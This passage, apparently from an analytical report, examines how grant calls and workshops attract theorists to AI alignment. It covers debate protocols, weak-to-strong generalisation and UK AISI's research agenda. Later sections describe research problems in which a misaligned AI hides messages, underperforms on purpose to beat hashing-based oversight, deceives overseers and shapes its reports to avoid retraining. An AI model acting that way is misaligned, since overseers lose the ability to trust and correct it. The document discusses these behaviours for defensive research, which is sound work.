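Aaronson, who spoke remotely, already had a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, and he used the talk to invite doctoral students and postdocs to apply to his group in Austin. He also asked the alignment community to send him problems, since he wanted the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop". A conference may therefore bring people into the field indirectly, through an established theorist who can offer students a salary. The postdocs were due to start in autumn 2026, so it is too early to look for their papers.

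He also described a problem he had recently learned from Eric Neyman of ARC. Its practical motivation is to find out how much it helps researchers trying to understand a trained model to have the training data and the whole training process as well as the finished model. The abstract version treats training as an efficiently computable function $f$ that turns a long string $x$, the data and randomness, into a much shorter string $f(x)$, the model. Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from $x$ but hard to compute from $f(x)$ alone. The problem is whether there is always a short digest of $x$, about as long as the model and itself easy to compute, that makes those properties easy to compute.

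Aaronson suggested a possible counterexample from cryptography. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$, and let $f(x) = b^x \bmod N$ for a suitable number $b$. Anyone who knows $x$ can quickly compute $c^x \bmod N$ for any other suitable $c$. A short digest, the remainder when $x$ is divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$, would also be enough, but nobody knows how to compute it, or any substitute, without factoring $N$. The problem is attractive because a complexity theorist can work on it with familiar tools and no knowledge of neural networks. But real training might never behave like modular exponentiation, in which case we would learn little about real models from a counterexample of this kind.

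Aran Nayebi, an assistant professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, presented two alignment papers he had posted earlier in 2025. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a conversation in which several agents must agree, approximately and with high probability, about many tasks. It extends Aaronson's 2005 result on how much communication agreement requires. Nayebi proves that reaching agreement becomes intractable when there are too many tasks or agents, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. He therefore recommends encoding a small set of values that people can agree on, such as willingness to be switched off, rather than trying to encode all human values. The conference wanted to encourage this kind of theory, but the papers existed before he arrived, and his slides list UK AISI's Challenge Fund as a funder.

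The evidence from London covers only about a year, too short a period to count newcomers' second papers. So far the public record shows who spoke but not which newcomers have continued working on alignment.

### Two debate papers with uncertain origins

University theorists published on alignment after these meetings, and two 2026 papers on debate show how hard it is to work out why they did.

Earlier mathematical work on debate mostly assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn this from a series of verdicts. In some cases, debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Errors by the judge also lead to more mistakes than they would in ordinary online learning. For any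 constant $d > 1$, there are problems on which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes if the judge may err in $k$ rounds.

Lechner and colleagues' paper has four authors, three of whom hold posts at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The paper may be connected to the April 2025 workshop, where Irving and Piliouras both spoke on debate, because IVADO paid for 32 Canadians to attend. But IVADO's report does not name them, and Lechner and colleagues present their paper as a response to earlier papers, which they could have read without attending.

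*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves the rules of debate. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, picks one to challenge. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob can pick one at random from her two thirds and catch a lie with probability at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, one error could change the answer, and he would have to check all 50. The new rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues prove that no other set of rules can do essentially better without making further assumptions about human judgement.

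Two of the four authors are at Austin, where Aaronson runs his group, and another is at Berkeley, home of the Simons Institute. The fourth, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, helped invent the debate protocol that the paper improves on. Workshops are meant to produce this kind of collaboration between university theorists and a researcher at an AI lab, but these four could equally have met through a grant, a former colleague or an email.

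Some organisers combine meetings with research funding. The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit, held technical meetings on cryptography, security and AI in 2022 and 2023, and the institute's *2024 AGI* describes a further workshop and a new grants programme for work on the same subjects. UK AISI announced its conference alongside a £15 million research fund. If a theorist attends one of these meetings, wins a grant and publishes for five years, nobody will be able to tell how much the meeting contributed. The clearest evidence for workshops would be an attendee who kept publishing without ever applying for the money.

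## Grant calls from foundations, companies and governments, 2023 to 2025

Grant calls pay for research itself, which workshops rarely do, and their effects are easier to trace because researchers acknowledge their funders in papers. Five funders ran calls between 2023 and 2025 that theorists could have used to start work on alignment: the US National Science Foundation (NSF), OpenAI, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Only ARIA specifically sought mathematicians. The Alignment Project came later, and UK AISI chose 60 projects for it from more than 800 applications.

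### What a funder has to decide

The wording of a call largely determines who applies. If a funder asks for "AI safety", applicants can interpret the term themselves, and many will decide that their existing work already qualifies. This is harder when the call states a precise problem, but then the funder has to choose a good problem and describe it in terms that outsiders can use. The lack of such descriptions had kept many theorists out of the field.

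Theorists mostly need time, so the size of an award matters less to them than to experimenters. They spend money on a doctoral student, a postdoc or relief from teaching, all of which a fairly small grant can pay for if it lasts long enough.

NSF uses outside reviewers, who tend to look for a record in the subject, which newcomers lack. A funder's own staff can take more of a chance on newcomers, though they may favour work that resembles their own research. They may also have to work quickly. OpenAI had 2,700 applicants and promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which required reviewing almost 100 applications a day, including weekends.

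Funders can also offer help along with money. NSF planned an annual meeting of the researchers it funded. OpenAI offered graduate students computing power, but its announcement did not mention supervision, a serious omission for a student whose professor knows nothing about alignment.

### Why a year is rarely enough

A complexity theorist who publishes four papers a year and moves completely to alignment might publish none in the first year, while she reads and looks for a question, then two in the second and four in the third. By the end of the third year she would have six papers instead of twelve.

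Suppose a theorist would lose six papers by moving into alignment, and a one-year grant frees her from teaching for long enough to write one extra paper. She would still be five short, so it makes much more sense for her to find a question that her existing tools can answer, spend a few months on it, publish one paper and return to her old field. This isn't dishonest, and the funder gets a paper for its money. A three-year grant with the same yearly benefit would cover half of her loss and would still be running when she began to produce good work in the new field.

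The people she might hire are in a worse position. A postdoc who starts a one-year contract in September has to apply for the next job that autumn, with papers from the old field. A doctoral student needs perhaps five years of funding, so she can admit one on a one-year grant only if other money, probably for work in the old field, pays for the other years.

OpenAI offered a student grant of $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $500,000 over four years so that two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. The Princeton grant came to $62,500 per student per year, less than half of OpenAI's amount, and also had to cover teaching and the development of a course. But it gave the students time to try the subject and find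 out whether they were good at it.

### What it costs to change a scientist's mind

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, tried to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which lets biomedical researchers propose their own subjects but also publishes calls on subjects it chooses. Myers looked at how scientists' willingness to apply to a call depended on how close it was to their previous work and on how much money they could expect.

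Myers found that it took a lot of money to get scientists to work on even slightly different topics. But the scientists who pursued these targeted grants seemed to be more productive, which might more than make up for the extra cost.

It is unclear how well this carries over to theorists. They should probably need less money to change subject, since a biologist may have to replace equipment and retrain a laboratory and a complexity theorist does not. But many American biomedical researchers depend on grants for their salaries, while a mathematician with a permanent post can ignore a call without losing pay. Doubling the award might do very little to attract people like Aaronson, who wrote that money was not the main thing that would draw him in.

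The scientists in Myers's data mostly moved between neighbouring biomedical topics, where they kept the same journals and many of the same colleagues. Moving from complexity theory to alignment is a bigger change, unless somebody has already translated an alignment problem into complexity theory. If Myers is right that distance makes a move expensive, funders might get more from paying for good problem statements than from increasing their awards. As far as is known, nobody has tested this on theorists.

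### NSF and the meaning of safety

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million in two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four, which was long enough for a researcher to change fields.

NSF required applicants to define safety for a whole system that contained a machine-learning component, state the assumptions under which it held, and provide a way to check it. They also had to test their methods through simulations, prototypes and actual systems. NSF would return a larger proposal without review if it included no experiment on an actual system. Theorists could apply, but they probably needed an engineer as a partner.

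NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. It had reason to limit the call's scope, but this limit affected cryptographers, who begin almost every problem by asking what an adversary could do. If alignment resembles the world that Irving calls Adversaria, the call ruled out the people with the most suitable training.

For the first round, NSF announced 11 projects sharing $10.9 million, or almost $1 million each. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Two were explicitly about generative AI. One, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, aimed to verify and enforce constraints on what a model generates. The other, Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety", sought mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. Of the 11, only the Harvard project was plainly a theory project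 about alignment, although several others included theorists. One at the University of Pennsylvania, for instance, combined machine-learning theory with robotics and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

The researchers met at that university in February 2025. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), Alur and colleagues' report on the meeting, most of them had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). The organisers therefore invited specialists in learning theory and language models from outside the programme.

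Control theorists already had a good definition of safety. They choose a set of safe states and prove that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. For a small drone in a room, the set could be every position below the ceiling. Researchers have long produced such proofs, which are useful, but it is much less clear what the set would contain for a system that does research or gives advice. The participants agreed that no single concise definition of safety existed. One of their four working groups discussed attacks and defences, the subject NSF had left out.

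By the test used here, most of this work doesn't count as a new line of outside research on alignment. The investigators came from outside the alignment community, but many were already working on their own kind of safety before the call, and NSF paid them to continue. NSF ran a second round in 2024 and has since archived the call. The Harvard project is the one most worth following, though it may be too early to say even that. Three-year awards from the first round end around now and four-year awards run into 2027, so we can't yet tell who will continue without the money.

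### OpenAI's problem and the theorists who took it up

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The programme offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals, as well as fellowships for students. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring in new people.

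TTIC's *Research Highlight*, from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, gives the number of awards as 50, or 1.9% of applicants. If OpenAI spent the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000. Yu Meng at the University of Virginia received that amount for a project that includes a comparison of human and AI-generated training data.

At least three of the 50 awards went to theorists, all for work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the first direction OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI's researchers had just published experiments on it, in which they trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. The weak model stood in for a human supervisor and GPT-4 for a superhuman system. GPT-4 usually did better than the weak model, although it might have been expected to learn the weak model's mistakes. OpenAI also found that this simple form of training was not enough.

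A learning theorist can start from there without knowing much else about alignment. When does a student outperform its teacher, and by how much? Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur gave an answer in May 2024 that relies on a fact about projections. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_w$ the weak teacher's answers, and $f_s$ the function closest to those answers among all the functions the student can learn. Suppose that those functions include the truth, and that any average of two of them is also one of them. Then, with squared error,

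$$\|f^* - f_s\|^2 \leq \|f^* - f_w\|^2 - \|f_s - f_w\|^2.$$

So the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is no more than 0.20. The student improves because it can't reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. A student flexible enough to copy all of them will agree with its teacher completely, so the guaranteed gain is zero. This is somewhat worrying, since a superhuman system would presumably be very good at copying. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, gives this disagreement, called the misfit, as one measure of how far a student can outperform its teacher.

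*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, May 2024) credits an OpenAI grant for part of its support. Two other theorists, Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton, had won their joint OpenAI award only that April, so Lang and his colleagues had probably done most of the work before any grant money could have made much difference. The call for proposals might have prompted the work, or they might simply have read OpenAI's paper on the subject.

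In October 2024, Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, also credited an OpenAI grant. Benign overfitting is what happens when a model fits all its training data, mistakes included, and still predicts well on new examples. Sahai had worked on this in simple linear models since at least 2020. In the new setting, the weak model labels a large number of examples and the strong one fits those labels exactly. For a new example, the student's score behaves like

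$$\lambda x + g,$$

where the sign of $x$ is the right answer and $g$ is random noise on the same scale. The number $\lambda$ is the amount of true signal that survives training on the weak labels, divided by the contamination that training adds. The student gives the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\lambda.$$

The student guesses at random when $\lambda = 0$, is right 75% of the time when $\lambda = 1$, and is right about 90% of the time when $\lambda = 3$. Wu and Sahai prove that as the problem grows, $\lambda$ increases without limit in one regime, so the student becomes almost perfect, and falls towards zero in the other, so the student does no better than guessing.

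They acknowledge that real models don't show such a sharp change. The theory assumes that the features are normally distributed and that the right answer depends on only one of them. It applies to real networks only under conditions such as very light fine-tuning, where a network behaves almost like a linear model.

Both theorems assume a student model that only fits labels, so they address the supervisor's ignorance but not the possibility that the student could give the right answer but deceptively withholds it. They are still alignment research, because supervisors' mistakes are a large part of the problem.

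Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, including Li and Arora, show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025) that a student can beat its teacher just because it is bigger, without any pretraining, and that there are limits to how far ahead it can get. Some of the effect in OpenAI's experiments may therefore have nothing to do with what GPT-4 had already learned.

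### Did the Fast Grants produce lasting research?

Research on weak-to-strong generalization has continued. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extended the framework of Lang and his colleagues to study which kinds of training data produce the effect. In October 2026, almost three years after OpenAI stated the problem, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* cited Wu and Sahai's paper and several other theoretical papers on the question.

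It is less clear which grantees pass the test. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan have the strongest case on continuation because other people used their result, though this counts only if those people had no money from the same programme. It is harder to say whether they were newcomers. As the data-centric paper points out, researchers have long studied how to train models on unreliable labels, under names such as weak supervision and semi-supervised learning. That counts against them, although the older work did not usually ask how a student could surpass a less capable supervisor. On balance they deserve credit for a new question, but a strict judge could reasonably say that they reframed an old subject.

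Wu and Sahai look more like newcomers. Their first paper on the subject came out two years ago this month, and a citation alone does not show that others are building on it, so their case is undecided. Li and Arora's case can stay open until 2027, because their paper with Medvedev came out in 2025.

The breakup of OpenAI's superalignment team makes it harder to say what the grants could have achieved. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, when it still had about 25 other members according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI dissolved it that month. By late August, Fortune also listed Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong experiments, among the departures. OpenAI had credited all three on its announcement of the grants.

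OpenAI had hoped to rally researchers around a project that ended within half a year, but it did not cancel the grant money. In November 2024, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced an award to support the doctoral work of Constantin Venhoff, who studies the internal reasoning of language models. However, a theorist with a new result in 2025 could no longer take it to the team that had posed the question.

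There is no sign of a second round. OpenAI later launched a safety fellowship, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports, and put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, this money came with no selection process of its own. OpenAI had drawn several theorists to one well-chosen problem, but it now leaves the choice of problems to a government institute.

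### ARIA's category theorists

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, took a different approach with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme by telling mathematicians what to make. The theory teams were to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write a model of some part of the world, a specification of what should happen there, and a proof that a controller meets the specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a single dissertation-length document defining these languages.

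A supermartingale certificate, the subject of Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, is an example of the kind of proof involved. For a system that moves at random between states, some of them unsafe, the certificate is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. If $V$ starts at 0.01, the risk is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

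Finding such a function may be very difficult, but checking one is much easier, so a powerful AI system could do the searching. The guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, though, and doesn't cover dangers that the model leaves out.

ARIA wanted languages that could describe and combine many kinds of system, so it turned to category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and fit together. The first 18 theory projects on its list include work on string diagrams (a way to draw how processes connect), quantitative logic and categorical probability. The project leaders come from Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn, among other places, and two are independent researchers. NSF could not have funded the independents or the foreign universities. Nearly all the leaders seem to be theorists, a far higher proportion than in any of the other four programmes.

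But ARIA attracted so many theorists partly by asking for work they already knew how to do. A specialist in string diagrams for random processes could join Safeguarded AI and carry on with the same work. This may be just what the programme needed, and it avoids the lost year in the example above, but it also makes it hard to tell whether anyone has changed subject. Vanessa Kosoy, who led a project on the learning theory of AI safety, did not, since she had been working on alignment for years.

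The programme's purpose has also changed. The theorists' brief is about verifying AI systems, but ARIA now describes the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and its open funding is for cybersecurity. That is sensible when AI agents can attack real networks, but it makes alignment less central to the programme. A mathematician who joined to work on AI safety might find the work being applied to other problems.

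ARIA lists 11 of those 18 projects as active and seven as closed, including Kosoy's. A closed project may have finished as planned, so we can't infer much about success from the label. Better evidence will be whether people from the closed projects go on to publish about AI systems or return to pure category theory, but for most of them it is too early to know.

One researcher supported by ARIA, Vinayak Pathak, has worked on a problem closer to the centre of alignment. He co-wrote the paper by Lechner and colleagues on debaters who have to learn how their judge decides, and he thanks both ARIA and Coefficient Giving without naming a programme. The paper may therefore have come from a grant, though it could also have grown out of a workshop.

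### Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences

Open Philanthropy opened its largest technical call in February 2025, with about $40 million for 21 research areas. Most involved experiments on language models, such as trying to break their safeguards or detect when they hide their abilities. Two were about building trust from first principles. One was estimating, from a model's internals, how often it would misbehave in ways too rare to show up in tests. The other was the theoretical study of why training settles on one function when many others fit the data equally well.

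It is unclear how much of the money went to theorists. The two areas make up about a tenth of the list, but their share of the awards could be different, and theorists could also apply under other headings. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported theorists in other ways, including its grant to Aaronson. The awards at one university lean towards experiments. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, reports that Coefficient Giving awarded the university's faculty more than $800,000 for work on failures of generalisation, unintended behaviour by AI agents, and models that collude with the systems monitoring them. Theory could be useful for some of these subjects, especially collusion, which economists have long studied in markets.

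Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, spent around $10 million on its first safety science awards, which funded 27 projects. At Ohio State, three faculty members shared $500,000 for AI safety research, and a fourth received $92,364 to work on the safety of language models in use. These sums would pay for a theorist and a student for a while, but the research topics are again mainly experimental.

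The foundation opened two more calls in 2026. One, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered awards of $5 million or more. The other, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Both closed in May 2026, less than five months ago, so there is no research to judge yet. An award of $5 million would pay for a large laboratory with a lot of computing, but few theorists would know how to use that much money.

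Coefficient Giving's smaller programme for career development and transition may be more useful to someone who wants to leave an old field. It is for individuals and takes applications all year, so a theorist can apply for funding to learn the subject before having a project to propose.

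## The Alignment Project, a government call written for theorists

On 30 July 2025, UK AISI opened the Alignment Project, a grant call with more than £15 million to spend and a list of questions that a theorist could understand without having studied alignment. The UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, invited applications from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". The other backers at the launch included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and two Canadian bodies.

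The project's £15 million, then worth about $20 million, was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's funding for technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at around $12 million.

### How the call worked

According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. Awards would normally run from £50,000 to £1 million, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed larger ones. Grantees could also get cloud computing and support from a UK AISI researcher who knew the field and would discuss ideas with them throughout the project.

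Applicants first sent a short expression of interest by 10 September. UK AISI scored it on whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a Research Sponsor, a staff member whose job was to help them improve it. A separate panel made the final assessment. Excluding the sponsors was sensible, because they would want the proposals they had worked on to win.

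The sponsors directly addressed the shortage of mentors. A complexity theorist on the shortlist had a month of regular contact with someone who could tell her which version of her question mattered. Newcomers with OpenAI's student grants had needed to find their own supervision.

Other rules suited theorists less well. UK AISI wanted "clear, tangible outputs" that could feed into applications or policy, which is hard to promise for a proof that some oversight method cannot work. It paid monthly in arrears, against milestones. A university can wait for its money, but an independent researcher may have to live on savings, and nobody can sensibly schedule a lemma for March. (In exceptional cases UK AISI would consider one payment in advance.)

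The timetable was also short for the people the call was most meant to attract. Researchers had six weeks in late summer to apply, and UK AISI stopped taking questions after the first two. That was easily enough time for somebody with a project ready, but somebody new to alignment had to read the agenda, find a question and write a plan.

None of the five criteria covered whether the work would have gone ahead without the grant. By contrast, UK AISI's *Grants* says that proposals to its smaller Challenge Fund should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can bluff, but they at least have to explain why a project isn't one they were already doing.

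### An agenda sorted by discipline

The call appealed to theorists mainly through its research agenda. UK AISI divided the agenda by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advised readers to go straight to their own subject, so a complexity theorist could skip the parts about experiments on language models.

Each problem comes with a summary, an explanation of why it matters for AI safety, some reading and usually a numbered list of smaller questions. UK AISI gives complexity theorists nine problems with 34 numbered questions in total, and economists four problems with 14.

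The call's list of problems addresses the old complaint that alignment lacked well-stated ones. If a few people who understand alignment translate its problems into theorists' terms once, hundreds of theorists can start from the result. The list also helps reviewers see that complexity theorists are qualified to work on, for example, a question about interactive proofs, even though most would be turned away if judged on past work in AI safety.

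This approach depends on the translation preserving what was important about the original problem, which applicants can't easily check. If the translators get it wrong, newcomers will solve the wrong problem. Two of UK AISI's seven outside advisers for the project, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theorists. Lincoln argues for provable guarantees on the grounds that a solution to alignment must hold up under optimisation pressure, that is, when a capable system is in effect searching for the solution's weak points.

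Some of the questions are more ready to work on than others. One is whether a theorist can remove a factor from the bound on circuit size in a particular debate protocol, or prove that the bound can't be improved. Any referee could tell whether a paper had settled that. Another is which situations in AI safety one can model as a small circuit that calls on larger procedures nobody fully understands, which leaves the theorist to find a specific problem first.

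The coverage is uneven too. Nine of the ten questions listed under debate concern prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Irving helped to devise. UK AISI warns that the amount of detail mostly reflects what its team and collaborators had worked on and shouldn't be taken as a sign of importance. Still, a newcomer will naturally pick the subject with the most precise questions, so the agenda probably steered complexity theorists towards extending the funder's own research.

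### A question for complexity theorists

One problem in the call concerns tasks with many acceptable answers. An AI system asked for a research plan might have a thousand to choose from that look equally good. If it had a hidden aim, it could always pick the plan that served that aim, perhaps by leaving a weakness in some software for later or by hiding a message in its wording. A reviewer who judged each plan on its merits would find nothing wrong. UK AISI calls this exploitable search and wants methods that would force the system to choose at random with respect to any such aim.

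It mentions hashing as an obvious start. A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits that looks random. If the overseer picks a string of $k$ bits and accepts only plans whose hash equals it, only about one text in $2^k$ qualifies. In a well-known result from complexity theory, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random hashing in a similar way in the 1980s to cut a large set of solutions down to one.

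The method fails if the overseer hashes the text of the plan, because the system can keep the plan it wants and change the wording. If the text has thirty places where either of two synonyms would do, the system can write $2^{30}$ versions, about a billion. With a 20-bit hash, around $2^{30}/2^{20} = 1{,}024$ of them will pass, so the hash limits the system's wording but not its choice of plan.

The overseer therefore has to hash the substance of a plan. Suppose the plan comes down to ten yes-or-no decisions and all 1,024 combinations are acceptable. If she hashes the list of decisions to ten bits, one combination will pass on average, and the system has almost no choice left. But someone has to extract the decisions from the text in a way that the system can't manipulate, and for something like research advice it isn't clear what the decisions would be.

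She also has to know how many acceptable plans exist. A system that deliberately underperformed could show her only 16 of the 1,024. She would then choose a four-bit hash, which cuts 16 plans to one, and the system would secretly have about 64 to choose from. UK AISI asks for restrictions that withstand such underperformance. It also asks whether one could instead prove that a system is picking arbitrarily among equally good options.

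A complexity theorist could start on this immediately, since the counting and hashing are familiar. The difficult part is defining the substance of a plan, and complexity theory has no special tools for that. Aaronson's worry about stating alignment mathematically applies here on a smaller scale.

### A question for economists

The economics part of the agenda includes Carroll's theorem on contracts. UK AISI also draws on a model of persuasion that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In the model, a sender decides in advance how it will report what it knows, and a receiver who knows how the sender reports responds rationally to what she hears. UK AISI asks what an overseer in the receiver's position can do if the sender is a misaligned AI system that she knows is trying to deceive her.

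As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system produces 100 pieces of research, of which 30 are sound. The overseer can't check them herself, and will use any piece with at least a 50% chance of being sound. The system's goal is to get as many used as possible. If it recommended all 100, she would use none, because only 30% are sound. Its best policy is to recommend the 30 sound pieces and 30 of the unsound ones. She uses all 60, even though she knows half are unsound. The system gets twice as many pieces accepted as it would by recommending only the sound ones, without misleading her about the odds.

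Now suppose she announces and follows a stricter rule, using the pieces the system marks as sound only if at least 90% of them are. The system can then add at most three unsound pieces to the 30 sound ones, because 30 out of 33 is 91% and 30 out of 34 is only 88%. She learns much more from its report, even though the system's objective hasn't changed.

UK AISI asks whether economists can design rules that have this effect, for example by limiting the form a message can take, and how much the model depends on its assumptions. In the example it depends on them heavily:

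- The overseer has to know how the system decides what to vouch for, which is close to what alignment researchers are trying to find out in the first place.
- She has to keep to the strict rule even when it makes her throw away a batch that is 80% sound, which she would like to use.
- The system has to know which pieces are sound. If its own tests gave the wrong answer one time in five, only about 63% of the pieces that passed would be sound, and she would use none of them.

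The overseer can also retrain the AI system, a complication that senders in economics seldom face. UK AISI points out that a system that knows this may report in whatever way keeps its goals from being changed. An economist would have to work out what happens when the receiver can rewrite the sender's preferences after each report and the sender knows it. This is a new question for a well-developed theory, and it seems to be the kind of problem the agenda was meant to supply.

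### 800 applications, 60 awards

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. The UK government announced the awards in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which reports that the winners came from eight countries.

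At most 7.5% of applications succeeded, about four times the rate for OpenAI's Fast Grants. Only about one in eight got past the first stage, a short form that came before any help from a sponsor, but around three in five of the shortlisted proposals then won. Sponsors' help was most likely to benefit newcomers with good ideas and a weak grasp of the field, who were probably among the least likely to get through the first stage.

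UK AISI planned to finish the first stage within a week of the deadline, which would have meant reviewing more than 110 applications a day. It hoped to notify the winners in November, three months before the public announcement. The announcement came about five months after the deadline, though some applicants may have heard earlier.

The 41 rejected finalists could serve as the comparison group that Thomas-Walters found missing from talent programmes. They also had four weeks with a sponsor, so comparing those who narrowly missed out with the lowest-scoring winners would give a rough estimate of the effect of the money, separate from the mentoring. UK AISI would only need to check around 2028 who in each group was still publishing on alignment.

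### How much money went out

In February the UK government said more than £27 million was available. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported that more than £27 million had been awarded to over 60 projects in the first round. The total consists of the first £15 million and a further £12 million from new and existing backers.

The two statements most likely describe the same money before and after UK AISI committed it. OpenAI, whose £5.6 million was part of the increase, said its contribution would let UK AISI fund more of the proposals it had already vetted in the current round. If so, the average award was about £450,000. If UK AISI had awarded only the original £15 million, the average would have been £250,000. Both figures are approximate because grantees also receive computing, and nobody has published how much of the total is cash.

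The £12 million increase pays for about 27 projects at £450,000 each, so without it UK AISI might have funded around 33 of the 60.

### Who won

UK AISI or the winners' own institutions have publicised ten of the projects. UK AISI gave three as examples of the portfolio's range. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two more, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) covers one. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes the four Canadian awards. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is one of the Alignment Project's funders.

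| Leaders | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Rules and information for controlling AI agents | Theory |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Theory |
| John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | The data a system needs to reflect honest preferences | Theory |
| Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Theory |
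| Linglong Kong (Alberta) | Whether corrective training can be trusted | Theory |
| Bei Jiang (Alberta) | How to estimate very rare failures | Theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Training methods with predictable results | Theory and experiment |
| Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) | Simulated physics data as a test of how AI learns | Theory and experiment |
| LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's non-profit) | Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design | System building |
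| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (Tübingen) | Models that notice they are being tested | Experiment |

Judging by short descriptions written for the public, six of the ten are mainly theory and two more are partly so. These proportions can't be reliably scaled up to 36 or 48 of the 60, because UK AISI chose its three examples to show variety and press offices don't publicise awards at random.

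Some of the theory projects have an obvious bearing on alignment. Jiang's project starts from the fact that testing can't measure a very small failure rate. If a model fails on average once in a million answers, a tester who reads a million of them has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million answers without a failure. Statisticians have better ways to study rare events than waiting for one to occur, and Brooks reports that people who evaluate language models underuse them.

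Van Roy's project comes closest to the theoretical work that UK AISI seeks in its agenda. He plans to build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. Much of the argument about that risk is informal, and a good model would at least show which assumptions the argument depends on.

Far fewer of these people were new to alignment. LawZero and the Tübingen group were already working on AI safety, and Van Roy had already written about training language models on human ratings. Whether several of the others were new depends on how broadly alignment is defined, since statisticians were learning people's preferences from their choices long before chatbots.

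Bergemann and Morris look like the clearest newcomers. In its agenda, UK AISI cites their papers from 2005 and 2019 as the source of tools it wanted economists to use. When they applied and won, the agenda had worked as intended, in that two leading economists recognised a question built on their own research. But UK AISI already had them in mind when it cited them, and a personal email might have had the same result.

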